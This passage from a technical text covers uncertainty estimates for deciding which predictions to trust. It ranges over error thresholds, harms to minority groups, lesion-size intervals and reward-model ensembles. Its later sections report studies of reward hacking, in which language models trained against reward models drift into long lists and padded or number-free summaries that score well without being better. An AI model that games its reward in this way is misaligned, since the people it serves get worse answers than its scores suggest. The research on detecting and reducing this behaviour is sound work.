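To guarantee an average error for the cases it accepts, the company needs σ to be the right size as well as to rank the cases correctly. If σ is correct, the mean squared error of the accepted cases equals, on average, their mean variance. If the company promises a mean squared error of at most 1.5, it could accept all five forecasts with a σ of 1 °C and one with a σ of 2 °C, because (5 × 1 + 4)/6 = 1.5. But the observed errors were larger than a σ of 1 °C implies, so the mean squared error would be 1.74 with the sixth forecast picked at random. If every σ were divided by four, the mean variance of all ten forecasts would be only 0.16, so the company would accept them all and get a mean squared error of 2.34.

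The company could instead lower the threshold until the accepted cases in a held-out set meet the target. σ is then needed only to rank cases, because the held-out errors show how large errors tend to be. This works only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. Choosing the threshold that accepts the most cases while meeting the target also favours thresholds that met it by chance, so the company should check its choice on fresh data.

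Either way, the promise covers an average, so a single accepted forecast can still be far off.

### When deferring more cases harms a group

Keeping only the predictions with low variance can reduce the average error while increasing the error for a minority. Shah and colleagues found this in a partly synthetic dataset of annual medical expenses for 662 women and 338 men. A two-output network predicted the expenses from inputs such as age and body mass index, but not sex. As fewer predictions were kept, the error fell for women and rose for men. With a second design, which fitted the variance directly to squared residuals, the error rose for both groups. The test set had only about 200 people, so the exact curves are uncertain.

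They reproduced the effect with a simple example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The variance of the noise is

- 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂ for the majority, 90% of cases
- 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂) for the minority.

The model has no information about group membership, so the correct variance for an input is a weighted average of the two groups' variances, 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.015. This variance is perfectly calibrated over the whole population, but for the minority it rises with x₂ while the noise falls. The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from these formulas.

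| Cases accepted | Everyone | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 20% with the lowest variance given x₁ and x₂ | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.144 |
| 20% with the lowest variance given x₁ alone | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

Ranking by x₁ alone helps both groups, at the price of a higher average error.

Shah and colleagues want the mean squared error of every group to fall whenever the threshold falls, a property they call monotonic selective risk. They prove that it holds if the features behind the prediction and its variance are "calibrated for mean and variance", meaning that among cases with the same features, the target has the same mean and variance in every group. A group's error then equals the average σ² of its accepted members, and lowering the threshold removes the members with the largest σ². In the example, x₁ alone meets this condition, but x₁ and x₂ together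 do not. It would also be enough to meet the weaker condition that each group's expected squared error rises with σ, even if σ is too large or too small.

They also trained networks with a penalty that pushes the features towards such a condition. The networks need group labels only during training. In one test, they predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with those at least 20% Black as the minority group. The penalty reduced the area under the minority's risk-coverage curve from 0.0345 to 0.0296 and raised the majority's from 0.0040 to 0.0045. The minority's area was still more than six times as large, so a falling curve for every group does not mean equal accuracy across groups.

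### How far from a perfect selector?

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis (Rabanser, 2025), analyses the gap between a real selector and a perfect one, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. The evidence on this gap comes from classifiers. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a perfect selector is 100% accurate if it accepts up to 80% of cases, and 89% accurate if it accepts 90%.

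Rabanser divides the gap into five sources of error, including label noise, the limits of the model and ranking mistakes. He also explains that calibration alone can't close the gap, because it can correct the stated confidence without changing how the cases are ranked. For regressors, a large gap is normal even when the predicted variances are accurate, for the same reason that no model can match the oracle in AUSE.

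The tests of variance and feature density on images showed that distribution shift can undermine a threshold in regression. Gustafsson and colleagues also compared five selective methods across all 12 datasets, and every improvement in average interval coverage came with a smaller share of accepted images. A method that looks safer because its coverage is higher may therefore send reviewers many more cases than they can handle.

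### A medical test: the size of lesions

*Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (Kong, 2026) shows that intervals with excellent coverage can be useless for choosing cases. The models predicted how much a lesion's volume, estimated from two diameters, would change on a logarithmic scale between its fourth and fifth CT scans. Kong used conformal prediction to adjust the intervals with data from 19 patients, then tested them on 38 lesions from 26 other patients.

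| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Spearman correlation of width and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 95% | 2.60 | 0.0004 |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 2.79 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | 100% | 3.28 | 0.22 |

Deferring the lesions with the widest intervals would have reduced the error of the rest little, if at all. Coverage was high because the intervals were wide. On the original scale, the deep ensemble's average interval ran from about a quarter of the predicted volume to four times it, although the ensemble's typical error was a factor of about 1.5. The intervals were this wide partly because the calibration set was small. With 19 patients, a 95% conformal interval has to use the largest of their 19 scores.

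σ may have contained some information despite the low correlations. With 38 lesions, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily produce a sample correlation near zero, and even a well-calibrated model would show a low correlation if all the lesions were about equally hard to predict. Either way, these results don't give a doctor grounds for using interval width to choose which lesions to review.

### When training seeks out the errors

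Reward models are regressors that score a language model's answers during training. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that answer 2 is better than answer 1 is 1/(1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)). Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

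This training changes the answers that the reward model has to score. It favours answers with high scores, whether those scores come from real quality or from the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error of the highest-scoring answer then averages 1.77. A σ that is accurate for ordinary answers therefore understates the error for selected ones. Researchers use the terms reward hacking or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising at the expense of real quality.

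One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and replace the score with

mean − k × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the members' scores and k sets the strength of the penalty. This is the upper confidence bound with the sign of σ reversed. In Bayesian optimisation, a trial soon reveals whether an uncertain candidate is good. Here, no such trial corrects the score, so caution makes more sense than curiosity. The table shows the penalty at work on three answers, with k = 0.5.

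| Answer | Scores from five reward models | True quality | Mean | σ | Mean − 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The penalty moves A ahead of B, whose high mean comes from one faulty reward model. It doesn't correct C's score at any value of k, because all five models overrate C by the same amount.

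### Does the penalty work?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model to judge summaries. They took the labels from another trained model instead of from people so that they would know the true preference probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was at most 0.36. Using disagreement to choose which summaries people should compare was no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same model.

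*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported the original positive results. A large reward model served as the ground truth, and ensembles of five small ones learned from its preferences. Some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The penalty lowered each answer's score by a multiple of the ensemble's variance, not of σ. It prevented overoptimisation when the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. With flipped labels, all the ensemble methods improved the final true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, but the mean without a penalty still overoptimised.

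In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2 on this second penalty, which clearly lowered performance. Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the ensemble members during training with flipped labels. It grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was the members' mean prediction, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore drifts towards answers on which the members disagree, and the variance penalty limits this drift.

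The result was less favourable in *Helping or Herding?*, where Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and found little difference between the plain mean and the mean minus one σ. One possible reason is that they picked the best of at most 64 answers, which gives rare scoring errors far fewer chances to affect the choice.

The diversity of the ensemble members mattered more. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times. For the largest reward models, summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained members beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for members that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

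Even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately, they all shared some errors. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the members gave these habits high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push answers far from the human data, into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. A penalty on disagreement can't correct errors that all the members share.

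Disagreement can also be too large. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten reward models trained in the same way gave the same preferred answers very different scores, with a median variance between 3.8 and 5.1 depending on the dataset. Some of this variance may be harmless, because adding the same number to the scores of both answers in a pair does not change which one the model prefers. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so that scores from different models are comparable.

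*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks to estimate the uncertainty of a single reward model because ensembles need extra memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) points out, however, that methods based on a single model can still inherit its systematic biases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the ensemble's σ with disagreement among three simulated annotators. This adds information about ambiguous cases, but it would still not penalise a bias shared by the annotators and the reward models.

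In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that staying closer to the starting model in an earlier stage of training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained against the mean of three reward models and measured σ without penalising it. Over three levels of caution, their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146, and average σ rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This is weak evidence, because three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the gap between normalised reward and true performance was negative for most of training, the opposite of what reward hacking should produce.

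### Checks before relying on a threshold

A deployer can test for each of these failures before using a threshold:

- Plot the risk-coverage curve on held-out cases from the place of use, and compare it with deferring cases at random. In the lesion study, this would have shown that interval width hardly helped, despite coverage of 95% or more.
- Compare σ² with the squared error among the accepted cases alone. For the ten temperature forecasts, σ looked almost right overall but was too small for exactly the forecasts that the threshold would accept.
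- Draw a separate curve for each group that the decision affects. The medical expenses data show that the average can hide a rising error for a minority.
- Try a simpler rule, such as deferring large predictions. Such a rule slightly outdid the ensemble's spread in the short-range rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin.
- After deployment, measure the true outcome for a random sample of accepted cases. The carbon monoxide sensors changed while their readings stayed within the familiar range, so counting deferrals would not have been a reliable alarm.
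- Look for cases in which σ is too large. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people a service while its accuracy stays high, and proposes audits of calibration as part of the defence.
- If another system is optimising the score, have people read a sample of its highest-scoring outputs. The lists and padded summaries were easy to see in the text, but disagreement among the reward models did not reveal them.
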